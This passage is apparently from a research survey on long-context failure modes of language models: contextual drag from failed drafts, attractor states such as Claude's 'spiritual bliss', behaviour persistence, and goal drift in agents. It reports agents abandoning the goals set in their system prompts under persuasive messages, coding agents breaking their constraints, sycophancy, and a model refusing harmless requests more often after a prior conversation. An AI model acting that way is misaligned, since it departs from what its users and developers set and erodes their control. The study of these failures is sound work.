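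Huang and colleagues found that scores on the maths version partly recovered when they removed the model's earlier replies and kept the user's messages. They also took 96 turns from real conversations in which GPT-5.2 had carried over something unwanted from its earlier replies, and replaced those replies with unrelated text of the same length. The carry-over disappeared in all 96 turns. This was partly to be expected, since a model cannot copy a mistake that is no longer there, but it does suggest that the content of the replies caused the carry-over, and not just their length.

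### Contextual drag

In these conversations the model's old answers went wrong partly because the task was still incomplete. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed this cause in *Contextual Drag*. They gave thinking models a complete problem with one or two failed attempts, and told them to check each attempt before writing a new solution. Contextual drag is a model's tendency to give new attempts a structure similar to that of a failed attempt in its context.

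Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on eight tasks: four sets of competition maths problems, two sets of general and scientific questions, one on predicting how code behaves, and a number puzzle. The failed attempts came from the three open-weight models that did best on each task, so they were plausible. The researchers kept only problems that those three models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The losses therefore apply to problems of medium difficulty and would be smaller over a whole benchmark.

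The typical drop was 10 to 20%. The table shows the percentage of correct solutions in 16 attempts at each of ten problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition.

| Model | No draft | One failed draft | Two failed drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
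| gpt-oss-20b | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |

With one failed draft, GPT-5 got one fewer of its 160 attempts right, while gpt-oss-20b got 55 fewer right. GPT-5 fell further on the 2025 AIME problems, from 87.5% to 81.7%, and on a 2025 set from the Harvard–MIT tournament, from 91.1% to 84.8%. Because of the cost, Cheng and colleagues tested the proprietary models only on competition maths, where these models scored so high that they had little need for a draft. On the other tasks, every open-weight model's score fell.

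A draft makes the prompt longer and gives the model extra work, which could explain some of the drop in scores. But correct drafts generally raised scores, and the errors followed a recognisable pattern.

### Measuring the pull

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to show that shape. The player must combine four whole numbers with arithmetic operations, using each number once, to make 24. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers as leaves and the operations as branching points. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of changes (adding, removing or relabelling a leaf or branching point) that turns one tree into the other.

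Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the failed draft is (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), which makes 25. Changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign gives a correct solution, (6 × 4) × (3 − 2). Another correct solution, 3 × (6 + 4 − 2), has a different structure and is several changes away from the draft. A solution that stays close to a failed draft can therefore still be correct.

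For each problem, the researchers measured how far answers were from a failed draft, comparing answers written after reading the draft with answers written without it. In every model tested, answers written after reading the draft were closer to it. The pattern was similar with two failed drafts. Even when attempting a new answer, the models reused parts of the structure that had just failed.

### Warnings and correct verdicts

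To test whether the models had simply failed to notice that the drafts were wrong, Cheng and colleagues added a statement that the draft was incorrect and a warning not to copy it. Scores still fell substantially on every task except a set of questions that depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. In the Game of 24, the models' answers also resembled the draft more than answers written from scratch did.

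The researchers also looked separately at runs in which the model itself had explicitly and correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these runs, the two Nemotron models, which Nvidia trained for reasoning, largely recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft. But gpt-oss-20b solved only 28.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 17.5% across all runs with a draft and 51.9% without one. Selecting these runs favours problems that the model finds easy to judge, so the Nemotron recovery may be partly an artefact of this selection. The gpt-oss-20b result is more striking because the model did badly even on these favourable runs.

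This matters for any system that asks a model to repeatedly revise its own work. When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly received its previous solution as the next draft, its accuracy gradually declined, even though some of those drafts were correct. Sampling separate solutions and taking a majority vote steadily improved accuracy.

### Two partial fixes

One fix is to have the model clean the draft before using it, by either revising or filtering it. To filter the draft, the model first writes a general strategy without it, then keeps only the steps that look correct and useful. The table gives scores on the 2025 Harvard–MIT problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Cheng and colleagues didn't instruct the model to check the draft when they used the cleaned versions, so the fair comparison is with the fourth column.

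| Model and task | No draft | Failed draft, told to check | Failed draft, not told to check | Revised | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, maths | 58.6 | 20.5 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, science | 47.0 | 16.9 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Nemotron-32B, maths | 80.4 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
| Nemotron-32B, science | 66.8 | 49.4 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |

Removing the instruction to check the draft eliminated more than half of gpt-oss-20b's drop in score on the maths problems. Some of the largest drops for this model therefore reflect the combined effect of the draft and the instruction, although the draft alone still lowered its score by 16 points.

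Filtering was the more consistent of the two methods, perhaps because the strategy comes from a fresh start. Both methods at least double the cost of running the model, and neither restored every model to the score it gets without a draft. An agent that could discard the failed attempt would often do as well at lower cost.

The other fix is further training. Cheng and colleagues built 40,000 examples in which gpt-oss-20b correctly rejects a draft and then solves the problem as if it had never seen the draft, and another 40,000 in which it accepts a correct draft and reuses the answer. When given one failed draft, the model scored 40.6% on the 2024 AIME problems after training, up from 17.5%, but only 20.7% on the 2025 problems, up from 18.8%. The trained model also made worse use of correct drafts, which is a real drawback because an agent needs to build on its good work as well as abandon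 its bad work.

### Why thinking helped with the running sum

These results seem to contradict the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, where earlier wrong totals did not affect thinking models. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because both experiments used Qwen3 models, and Qwen3-32B lost 24 points on the AIME problems after reading a single failed draft.

The tasks differ in what the model has to read. In the running sum, each turn was a new subproblem, and a thinking model could ignore its old answers. In contextual drag, the draft is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve, and the instructions tell the model to go through it line by line. A failed proof also gives the model much more to imitate than a bare wrong total does, because it contains a whole approach.

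The evidence suggests that thinking protects a model when it can do its work without relying on the faulty text, as in the running-sum task, but does not make it generally resistant to errors in its context. The losses of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 in piecemeal conversations are consistent with this. However, no experiment here tested the same model on one task with both a faulty history it could work without and one it had to rely on. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also had only small losses, so strong enough reasoning may overcome most of the harm.

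Agents face both situations. Adding the next receipt is a new subproblem, but a coding agent whose fix has just failed a test has to retry the same problem with the failed fix still in its context. Thinking gives the least reassurance in the second case.

### Whether it matters who wrote the error

All the drafts in the contextual-drag tests came from open-weight models, so GPT-5 and Gemini were never tested on their own work. A model can clearly follow mistakes it didn't make, but testing whether it follows its own more readily requires keeping the text fixed and changing only the author.

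Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, came close. He placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and compared how often the model still reached the right answer:

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}$$

A model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time in one case and 20% in the other has a blind spot of 67%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models that do not use extended thinking, while models that do had a small or negative one.

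However, moving the error from the model's reply to the user's message also changes the model's task from continuing a reply to starting one. Tsui therefore makes claims only about a text's role in the conversation, not about who wrote it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89%, although the error was still in the model's own reply. That suggests much of the effect comes from how replies normally continue. In the ordinary training sets he examined, the typical example contained no words like "wait" or "hold on". In two large sets written by thinking models, it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

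The effect also looks smaller with natural errors. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and not corrected, and presented them in the user's message. The models caught only 4% to 11% of them. This is a lower limit on how many they could have caught, though some of the rest were presumably too hard for them to recognise.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) provides the best evidence that authorship affects whether a model keeps an answer. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model, and then chose again. It changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when the answer was visible. Seeing the answer had no such effect when the prompt attributed it to another model.

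Blind copying does not explain this. On a trivial question about which of two numbers is even, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one, and the model switched to the correct answer in 74.5% of trials. But the experiment measures how readily a model keeps a choice between two options, and keeping a first choice is often right. It doesn't measure how many new mistakes the model would make in later work.

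Studies that change only the label on a text find that models rate it higher when told they wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models rated text higher under their own name than under another model's. Six raised their scores for text labelled as their own and lowered them for text labelled as another model's. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found a preference of only 0.10 points on a seven-point scale and no difference in how often the model corrected the answer, so a slightly higher rating need not lead to a worse decision.

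Labelling a text as a model's own is also a weak substitute for having the model write it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) began with labels, then switched to drafts that the model had written earlier in the conversation. It offered each model a correction known to be good and compared how often the model that wrote the draft and a fresh model rejected it. The models that had written the drafts rejected corrections little or no more often than the fresh models. The study used four mid-range models because the strongest ones left too few errors to fix.

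A model may treat planted text as its own. When Huang and colleagues filled GPT-5.2's earlier turns with unrelated passages, it apologised in one case that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". Placing the passages in the model's turns was enough to produce the apology, so planted histories may be a fair test of the role label's effect. But a model tends to write text to which it already assigns a high probability, so its natural mistakes may be harder for it to spot than planted ones.

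None of these experiments measures whether a model's own error leads to more new errors over a long run than the same error attributed to another source. Testing this would require putting the same error in the same position, changing only the attribution, and then having the model work for many more turns. Tsui suggests passing one model's output to another as outside input, so that the second model can correct it more easily. This may help models that don't use extended thinking, but the contextual-drag results are a reason for caution, because the drafts in those experiments came from other models and still made the new solutions more like them.

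## Attractor states in repeated generation and conversation

A model that rereads a failed attempt tends to write another one like it. If it takes its own output as input for dozens of rounds, the text may settle into a pattern that has little to do with the starting text. Researchers call this pattern an attractor, a term from the mathematics of repeated processes.

### Approach, staying and return

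Take any number, halve it and add 5, then do the same to the result:

$$x_{n+1}=\tfrac{1}{2}x_n+5$$

Starting from 0 gives 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and starting from 100 gives 55, 32.5 and 21.25. Both sequences approach 10, and a sequence at 10 stays there. If someone then adds 8, the next values are 14, 12 and 11, on the way back to 10. The number 10 therefore passes three tests:

- Approach: the process gets there from many starting points.
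- Staying: once there, it doesn't leave by itself.
- Return: it comes back after a disturbance.

An attractor can also be a cycle. For example, suppose each step halves a number's absolute value, adds 5 and gives the result the opposite sign to the original number. Starting from 4, the sequence goes to −7, 8.5 and −9.25, and approaches a cycle that alternates between 10 and −10.

Some cycles are not attractors, because the process does not return to them after a disturbance. For example, repeatedly subtracting the current number from 20 turns 3 into 17 and 17 back into 3. If someone changes the 3 to a 4, the process alternates between 4 and 16 from then on.

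With a language model, what is fed back at each step is text instead of a number. Because generation is usually partly random, an attractor state is a kind of text or behaviour rather than one exact string, and a model counts as staying in it if it rarely leaves.

Some repetition is also inevitable if the software always picks the most likely token and the model sees only a fixed number of recent tokens. There are finitely many possible contexts, so one eventually recurs, and the output then repeats the same cycle. The first recurrence could take longer than the age of the universe, so a cycle is interesting only if it is short and starts early.

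### Repetition loops

At the smallest scale, a model repeats the same sentence over and over within one reply. Earlier studies summarised in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) found that models tend to repeat preceding sentences and that each repetition makes another more likely.

A hypothetical example shows why reinforcement matters. If a model has a 50% chance of leaving a loop after every repetition, only about one loop in a thousand continues past ten repetitions. If the chance of leaving starts at 50% and halves with each repetition, about 29% of loops never end.

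Repetition loops can clearly meet one test of an attractor, which is that the model stays in the loop once it enters, as when heavily compressed Qwen3 models got stuck in long answers. The model would plausibly also return to the loop after an interruption, because a new sentence leaves all the earlier repetitions in the prefix. The evidence that other text tends to move toward loops is weaker, because most text never enters one.

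### Paraphrase cycles

Wang and colleagues had eight models paraphrase human-written sentences and then repeatedly paraphrase their own output, for 15 rounds in all. In each round, the model was given only the latest version. Each version came to resemble the one two rounds earlier, rather than moving further and further from the original. In GPT-4o-mini's versions of a sentence about the US Senate, "serves as a safeguard to prevent" became "acts as a protection to stop" and then changed back.

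Their score for this is

$$\tau=\frac{1}{M-2}\sum_{i=1}^{M-2}\big[1-d(T_i,T_{i+2})\big]$$

where $T_i$ is the text after round $i$, $M$ is the number of rounds, and $d$ is the share of characters that must change to turn one text into the other. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. A text that had stopped changing would also score high, but neighbouring versions differed more than alternate ones did.

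Much of the two-round cycle may come from the instruction to paraphrase. A paraphrase has to differ from its input and keep the meaning, and the version before the input does both, so a model can follow the instruction by alternating between two texts. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model that earlier version and required the new one to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three rounds. Translating back and forth between two languages scored 0.87 for two-round repetition, which is unsurprising because every second text is in the same language.

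There is better evidence that the text moves towards something. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, fell over the rounds, as did the variety among the paraphrases the model produced at each round. The model would have had trouble reconstructing the original human sentence from its first paraphrase, but in later rounds, predicting a version from its paraphrase was about as easy as predicting the paraphrase from the version. The wording had moved from human phrasing to phrasing to which the model assigns high probability. Still, each sentence has its own cycle, and a proper test would start from several wordings of the same sentence and check whether they reach the same pair.

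For the return test, the researchers edited 5% of the text after every round. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonym swaps, to 0.66 with random insertions and deletions, and to 0.62 with changes in word order. The cycle persisted when they rotated among four prompts or four models. It also persisted as they increased randomness, until the output became nonsense. The cycle is therefore robust, but because the researchers edited the text every round, we can't tell how quickly it would recover from a single round of edits. The set-up also favoured cycles, because the software generated ten paraphrases each round and kept the most probable one. Keeping a random one instead weakened the pattern.

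### Spiritual bliss

In May 2025, Anthropic described conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card, the document of test results released with it. Researchers connected the copies and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They moved on to profuse gratitude and then to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic calls this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reports that it emerged without intentional training.

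The 90% figure refers to talk about consciousness, though it is often misapplied to the bliss itself. Anthropic says only that "most" conversations reached bliss by turn 30. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

All these conversations started from similar open invitations, so they are a weak test of whether conversations with different starts move toward the same state. Anthropic's automated safety evaluations are a stronger test because they gave Claude a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. Claude entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of them. One run began with plans for a criminal network with cryptocurrency laundering and ended with short Buddhist verses. The state therefore attracts some conversations that start far from it, although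 most of these runs did not reach it within 50 turns.

When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual stage. The state therefore seems to require that the copies have to keep talking after they run out of things to discuss. Anthropic did not report testing whether the copies return to the state after an interruption, such as an unrelated message in the middle of a blissful conversation.

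### Later models and other developers

The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares several generations. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns per model, using different phrasings of an invitation to act freely. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview most often discussed its uncertainty about its own experience (50%). The endings changed as well:

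| Model | Reported end state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Celebratory affirmations, infinity symbols and emoji | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Anthropic reports that the bliss pattern disappears entirely from the 4.5 generation onward. The models still ended up in repetitive states, but different ones.

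A newer study, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), got a different result for one of those models. The researchers had each of seven models talk to itself in five conversations of 60 messages. An AI judge assigned stretches of each conversation to one of six phases, the last two of which counted as bliss. Four models (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) reached those two phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

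The two findings on Sonnet 4.5 may be compatible, because the studies used different prompts and definitions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues counted any convergence on meditative or symbolic expression, while Anthropic's category describes a more specific kind of celebration. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also took their six phases from earlier work on this progression, so a judge that must choose among those phases may detect the progression too readily. Still, their result makes it hard to treat the state as peculiar to Claude Opus 4, and it is good evidence that conversations stay in the state once they reach it.

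### Debates between different models

Models have little to discuss in free conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had them debate 20 controversial topics, from school uniforms to the death penalty. One participant was told to support a position and the other to oppose it, over 20 turns. Seven models took part in the main experiment, sometimes debating a copy of themselves and sometimes another model. Claude Opus 4.5 debated only itself, for 10 turns.

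To compare the debates, the researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar content and style lie close together. They subtracted each topic's average and treated a model's last reply as the endpoint of the debate. Debates that began in the same region moved apart over the turns towards regions typical of each model.

They measured the separation with a "basin score". For a model $A$, let $W_A$ be the average squared distance from its endpoints to their centre. Let $D_{AB}$ be the average squared distance between an endpoint of $A$ and one of another model $B$. The score is

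$$S_A=\min_{B}\frac{D_{AB}}{W_A}$$

Ko and Geiping point out that every model scores above 1, and they read this as a sign that the regions are separate. But every model has to score above 1. If $g$ is the distance between the two centres, then $D_{AB}=W_A+W_B+g^2$, so

$$S_A=1+\min_B\frac{W_B+g^2}{W_A}$$

The score can't show whether the regions are separate. Two models with identical endpoints would each score 2 when compared with each other, yet four of the eight models score below 2 because the model nearest to them, Gemini Flash, has tightly packed endpoints.

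| Model | Basin score | Final spread ÷ initial spread | Pull towards partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 2.59 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

Another of their measures, the silhouette, is more informative. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to others with the same label than to the rest. Labelling endpoints by model gave 0.066, which is weak but above chance. Labelling them by topic gave −0.032, though subtracting the topic averages beforehand must have helped lower that score.

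The third column indicates whether debates on different topics converged on one state. If they did, their endpoints should be closer together than their first replies were. This was true for three models, while for the other five the debates moved further apart. Each model seems to have a recognisable region, but most of these regions are broad, and the debates within them don't converge on a point.

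Ko and Geiping checked whether the assigned roles caused the pattern by making both participants neutral discussants, and the models still separated. When they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the debates reached similar regions. The overall pattern also held when they used a different method to convert text into numbers. None of these checks tested whether a debate returns to its region after being disturbed.

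The debates between different models come closer to a disturbance. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the endpoints of two models when each debates itself, and $m$ the endpoint of $A$ when it debates $B$. The pull on $A$ is

$$\alpha=\frac{(m-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\|s_B-s_A\|^2}$$

This is 0 if $A$ does not move towards its partner's usual endpoint and 1 if it moves the whole way. Claude Haiku moved least and GPT-4.1 nano most, though nano had only one partner. With so many dimensions, random variation between runs tends to make this number positive even if the partner has no influence, so a simpler comparison is safer. The endpoints of two different models were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. This reduction in distance ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to about zero for Grok and Gemini Flash.

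The influence was often unequal. Nemotron moved much further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards Nemotron, though the difference between Haiku and Qwen was within the margin of error. Haiku also influenced what its partners wrote. It often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more than usual. Anthropic found the same habit in open-ended talk, where the conversation was the main topic in half of Haiku 4.5's exchanges with itself. The habit appeared both in a debate on zoos and after an invitation to talk freely, which is some of the best evidence that conversations approach the same state from different starting points.

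Haiku kept its style under pressure from its partner, but the pressure lasted until the final turn. An experiment could test whether models return to their usual style by removing the partner halfway through and continuing with a model whose style had changed, such as Nemotron.

### Persistence from one answer to the next

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied whether a behaviour in one answer makes the same behaviour more likely in the next. They looked at false answers, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). Each conversation consisted of questions on similar subjects, with the model's earlier answers left in the context.

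They treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. There are two states, behaviour present (+) and behaviour absent (−), and the measure of persistence is

$$\text{Tr}=P(+\mid +)+P(-\mid -)$$

This sum is 1 if the previous answer has no effect. It averaged 1.31 across three open-weight models and six datasets. Refusals were the most persistent, at nearly 1.6, and false answers the least, at about 1.1.

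A chain with a sum of 1.31 has a short memory. The influence of the starting state falls to 31% of its previous value at each turn, so only 3% remains after three turns. By then, the chain shows each behaviour at close to its long-run rate, wherever it started. However, Simhi and colleagues found small effects from two and three answers back, so the real memory is somewhat longer than this simple chain implies.

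Part of the persistence also comes from the questions. If two similar questions are both hard, a model may get both wrong without being influenced by its first answer. Mixing unrelated questions greatly weakened the persistence of refusals and sycophancy, but this is equally consistent with question similarity and with a real influence from the previous answer. In a better test on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers kept the question fixed and compared cases where the previous answer did or did not show the behaviour. The sums ranged from 1.03 to 1.20, averaging 1.10. The previous answer does matter, but apparently less than the headline figure suggests.

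The title refers to a "geometric trap". Simhi and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations at the start of answers with the behaviour, did the same for answers without it, and measured the angle between the two averages. Across models and datasets, larger angles went with more persistence (rank correlation 0.78). But when they shuffled the topics, persistence mostly disappeared while the angles stayed about the same. A large angle may help a behaviour persist, but it isn't enough by itself.

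### What could cause these states

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the Claude conversations to games of Chinese whispers with AI-generated pictures, which usually end in caricature. On this account, each reply slightly exaggerates a tendency in the one before. A small bias multiplied by 1.1 at every turn is 17 times as large after 30 turns, while one multiplied by 0.9 almost vanishes. Whether the bias grows or shrinks depends on whether the factor is above or below 1, as with the slope of the self-conditioning model.

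Amplification predicts a gradual change in one direction. The progression from philosophy to gratitude to bliss fits this prediction, as do Ko and Geiping's debates, where agreement generally rose and rebuttals became rarer. But among their neutral discussants, each model's stated opinion on the topic levelled off instead of growing ever more extreme. Amplification therefore does not apply to every tendency, and something else has to explain where it stops.

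Another explanation is that developers train models to play a particular character, and that without a user or a task, a model falls back on whatever that training reinforced most. This predicts different end states for different models, and new ones when the training changes. The comparison of Claude generations strongly supports it. (The lack of a user to keep a model in its role can also start persona drift, in which the model departs from its trained character.) The bliss-like conversations of Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen are harder to explain this way, unless their training has much in common with Claude's. Newer models could also have learned the pattern from published accounts of it.

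A third possibility is falling entropy, meaning that the model's probabilities concentrate on fewer continuations as it rereads its own text. Wang and colleagues measured this in paraphrases. Paraphrases by other models also became increasingly predictable to Llama 3 8B, so the effect is not specific to one model's weights. Falling entropy should produce short, repetitive endings whatever the topic, which fits the emoji exchanges and silences, but it doesn't explain why one model ends in Sanskrit and another in endless goodbyes.

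These explanations can all be true at once. Training may set the direction of the drift, amplification may move the conversation that way, and falling entropy may make it end in repetition. Experiments could still separate them. For example, replacing one speaker with a neutral script should stop the progression if amplification between the speakers is essential, but not if the model's character is enough to cause it.

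### Agents with a task

In almost all these experiments, everything the models read after the opening prompt came from a model, whereas an agent also receives observations, such as test results and user messages. If an outside source adds 3 at every round of the halving example, the sequence settles at 16 instead of 10, and if the added number keeps changing, the sequence never settles. Similarly, an attractor that determines the outcome of a closed conversation may be only one of several influences on an agent.

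Anthropic's observations fit this. Without an outside objective, its models sometimes invented a small task, but the conversation lost that structure within a few turns. The 13% rate in evaluations with tasks or roles shows that an assignment does not always prevent the bliss state. But those evaluations were conversations with an auditor, and a model can steer an auditor's messages off course much more easily than the output of a failing test.

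A settled conversation can also affect a later task. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished conversations before harmful requests, and the share of safe responses rose in every model that had room to improve. Grok 4.3 also refused about six times as many harmless requests. The bliss may have contributed little to this effect, because on DeepSeek V4 Flash a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less successful.

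Outside input helps only if it contains something new. In another test in the Mythos Preview system card, a user repeatedly sent only "hi". After about seven turns of confusion, the model typically began a running story or a series of fun facts, made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, and eventually shortened its replies to an emoji or a "hi". The user's messages gave the model nothing to respond to except its own earlier replies.

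An agent can end up in the same position while working on a real task. If it reruns a failing command without changing anything, it gets the same error message, which only adds another copy to the context. Such loops occur in agent benchmarks. The treasurer's agent is better protected as long as new receipts keep arriving. Two agents that only comment on each other's plans are more exposed, because each one's feedback is the other's output. In Ko and Geiping's debates, that was enough for one model's habits to spread to its partner.

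## Goal drift and persona drift over a long run

Over a long run, an agent's behaviour can depart from the objective its user or developer set, which is called goal drift. The term doesn't apply to two copies of a model chatting freely, because they have no assigned objective. Researchers measure goal drift by what the agent does, so agents that drifted for very different reasons can get the same score.

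Suppose the treasurer told the agent to record every receipt, however small. The ledger could still end up without any bus fares in several ways:

- The agent loses the instruction, for example because its summary at compaction leaves it out.
- It misreads the instruction and takes "receipt" to mean paper receipts only.
- It knows the instruction but doesn't act on it. Its notes say that it still has to add the bus fares, and it never adds them.
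- A committee member argues it out of the instruction by complaining that listing every fare wastes everyone's time.

The agent's past conduct need not contribute to these. It contributes when the agent has already skipped ten fares, for whatever reason, and skips the eleventh because the record shows it skipping fares.

Instructions can get lost without any such habit. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studied restrictions passed from one agent to another. A model that audited the handoffs found no loss when the acting agent received the restriction directly, but some loss in 28.3% of cases when the message put a deadline ahead of the restriction. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) uses "commitment drift" for cases where the goal is missing from later contexts, and "binding drift" for cases where the goal is present but the model attaches it to the wrong object. The two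 need different fixes, because repeating the goal doesn't help an agent that already has it in context but applies it to the wrong file.

### A fund manager under pressure

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test of goal drift. An agent manages the portfolio of a fictional hedge fund. Its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) sets one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is a trading quarter, in which the agent receives a budget, news and a list of stocks, and can look up emissions, buy and sell. The fast-growing stocks are the high-emission ones, so the agent can't pursue profit and low emissions at once.

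The score compares each run with a baseline run that had no competing goal. If the agent puts 80% of its available budget into stocks that fit its goal in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift through action is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Drift through inaction is the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks, minus the same share in the baseline. Arike and colleagues set negative differences to zero before averaging over 20 runs, so random variation pushes the scores up a little. An agent whose share is ten percentage points above or below the baseline, with equal chance, would average 0.05 without having drifted.

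In the pressure setting, the agent receives emails and news articles for 30 quarters that push the competing goal, such as a pension fund's complaint that the environmental policy is costing retirees money. The messages never instruct the agent to change its goal, and the fund's management never endorses them. Agents told to maximise profit still ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions with scores between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell significantly in every case when the system prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". The drift came mostly from the arguments in the messages, and appeals to helpfulness were more effective than blunt demands.

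The same kind of argument can sway coding agents. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents twelve programming tasks in random order, a constraint in the system prompt, and a codebase whose comments argued against that constraint. When the constraint put speed ahead of security and the comments urged security, GPT-5 mini went from no violations to breaking the constraint in every run by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the same constraint. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 were far more likely to break a constraint when the comments favoured security or privacy than when the comments opposed those values.

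Violations rose as the tasks went on, but each new task added both another argument and another example of the agent's own conduct to the context, so it is unclear which caused the rise. Some violations also increased without any hostile comments. A second check for only deliberate violations did not confirm those, so the agents had probably failed to follow the constraint rather than chosen to break it.

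### When the right behaviour changes

In Arike and colleagues' goal-switching setting, the agent's own history matters more. Under the system prompt, the agent must pursue profit until the fund reaches $5 billion in assets, then sell its high-emission stocks and minimise emissions. Nobody announces the switch, so the agent has to check the fund's assets itself. Buying oil companies is correct in the first phase, so when that phase ends, the context contains a long record of behaviour that the agent must stop copying.

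The first phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters after it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after a first phase of about 86,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without hostile messages. Drift scores were consistently higher for inaction than for action. The agents often bought the right new stocks but kept old ones they should have sold.

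Longer first phases produced more drift, which could be because the system prompt was further back in the context or because there were more examples to imitate. To separate these explanations, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with something else.

| Replacement for the first phase | Explanation under test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One message of the same length that repeats a single token | Distance from the system prompt | Much less drift, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score |
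| The same user messages, with a meaningless sentence in place of the agent's replies and tool use | Imitation of earlier replies | Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies |
| An empty context, with the portfolio unchanged | Complexity of the portfolio | No significant rise with the length of the first phase |
| Another model's first phase | Reasoning about the goal | GPT-4o mini did better on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history, and Sonnet worse on GPT-4o mini's, mostly not significantly |

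The results favour imitation over distance as the explanation for the drift. The empty-context test is the most convincing evidence, because removing the history eliminated the upward trend even though the agent faced the same unsold stocks.

The rest of the evidence is weaker than it looks. An agent that copies meaningless replies stops using its tools, which is scored as maximum drift even though the agent has taken up no other goal. Arike and colleagues tried to link the meaningless-reply test to ordinary drift by correlating the two sets of scores across five lengths of first phase. The six correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.89, and only one exceeded the threshold of about 0.88 needed to pass the usual 5% test with five points. Both sets of scores also tend to rise with length, so they would correlate to some extent whatever the cause. And all 20 runs of a given model continue from a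 single recorded first phase, so we can't tell how much the results depend on that history. Arike and colleagues call the evidence for imitation "only suggestive".

### Inheriting another agent's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the original test on newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families, with profit as the goal. All of them stayed at or near zero drift over 30 quarters of pressure. Only GPT-4o mini, kept for comparison, drifted.

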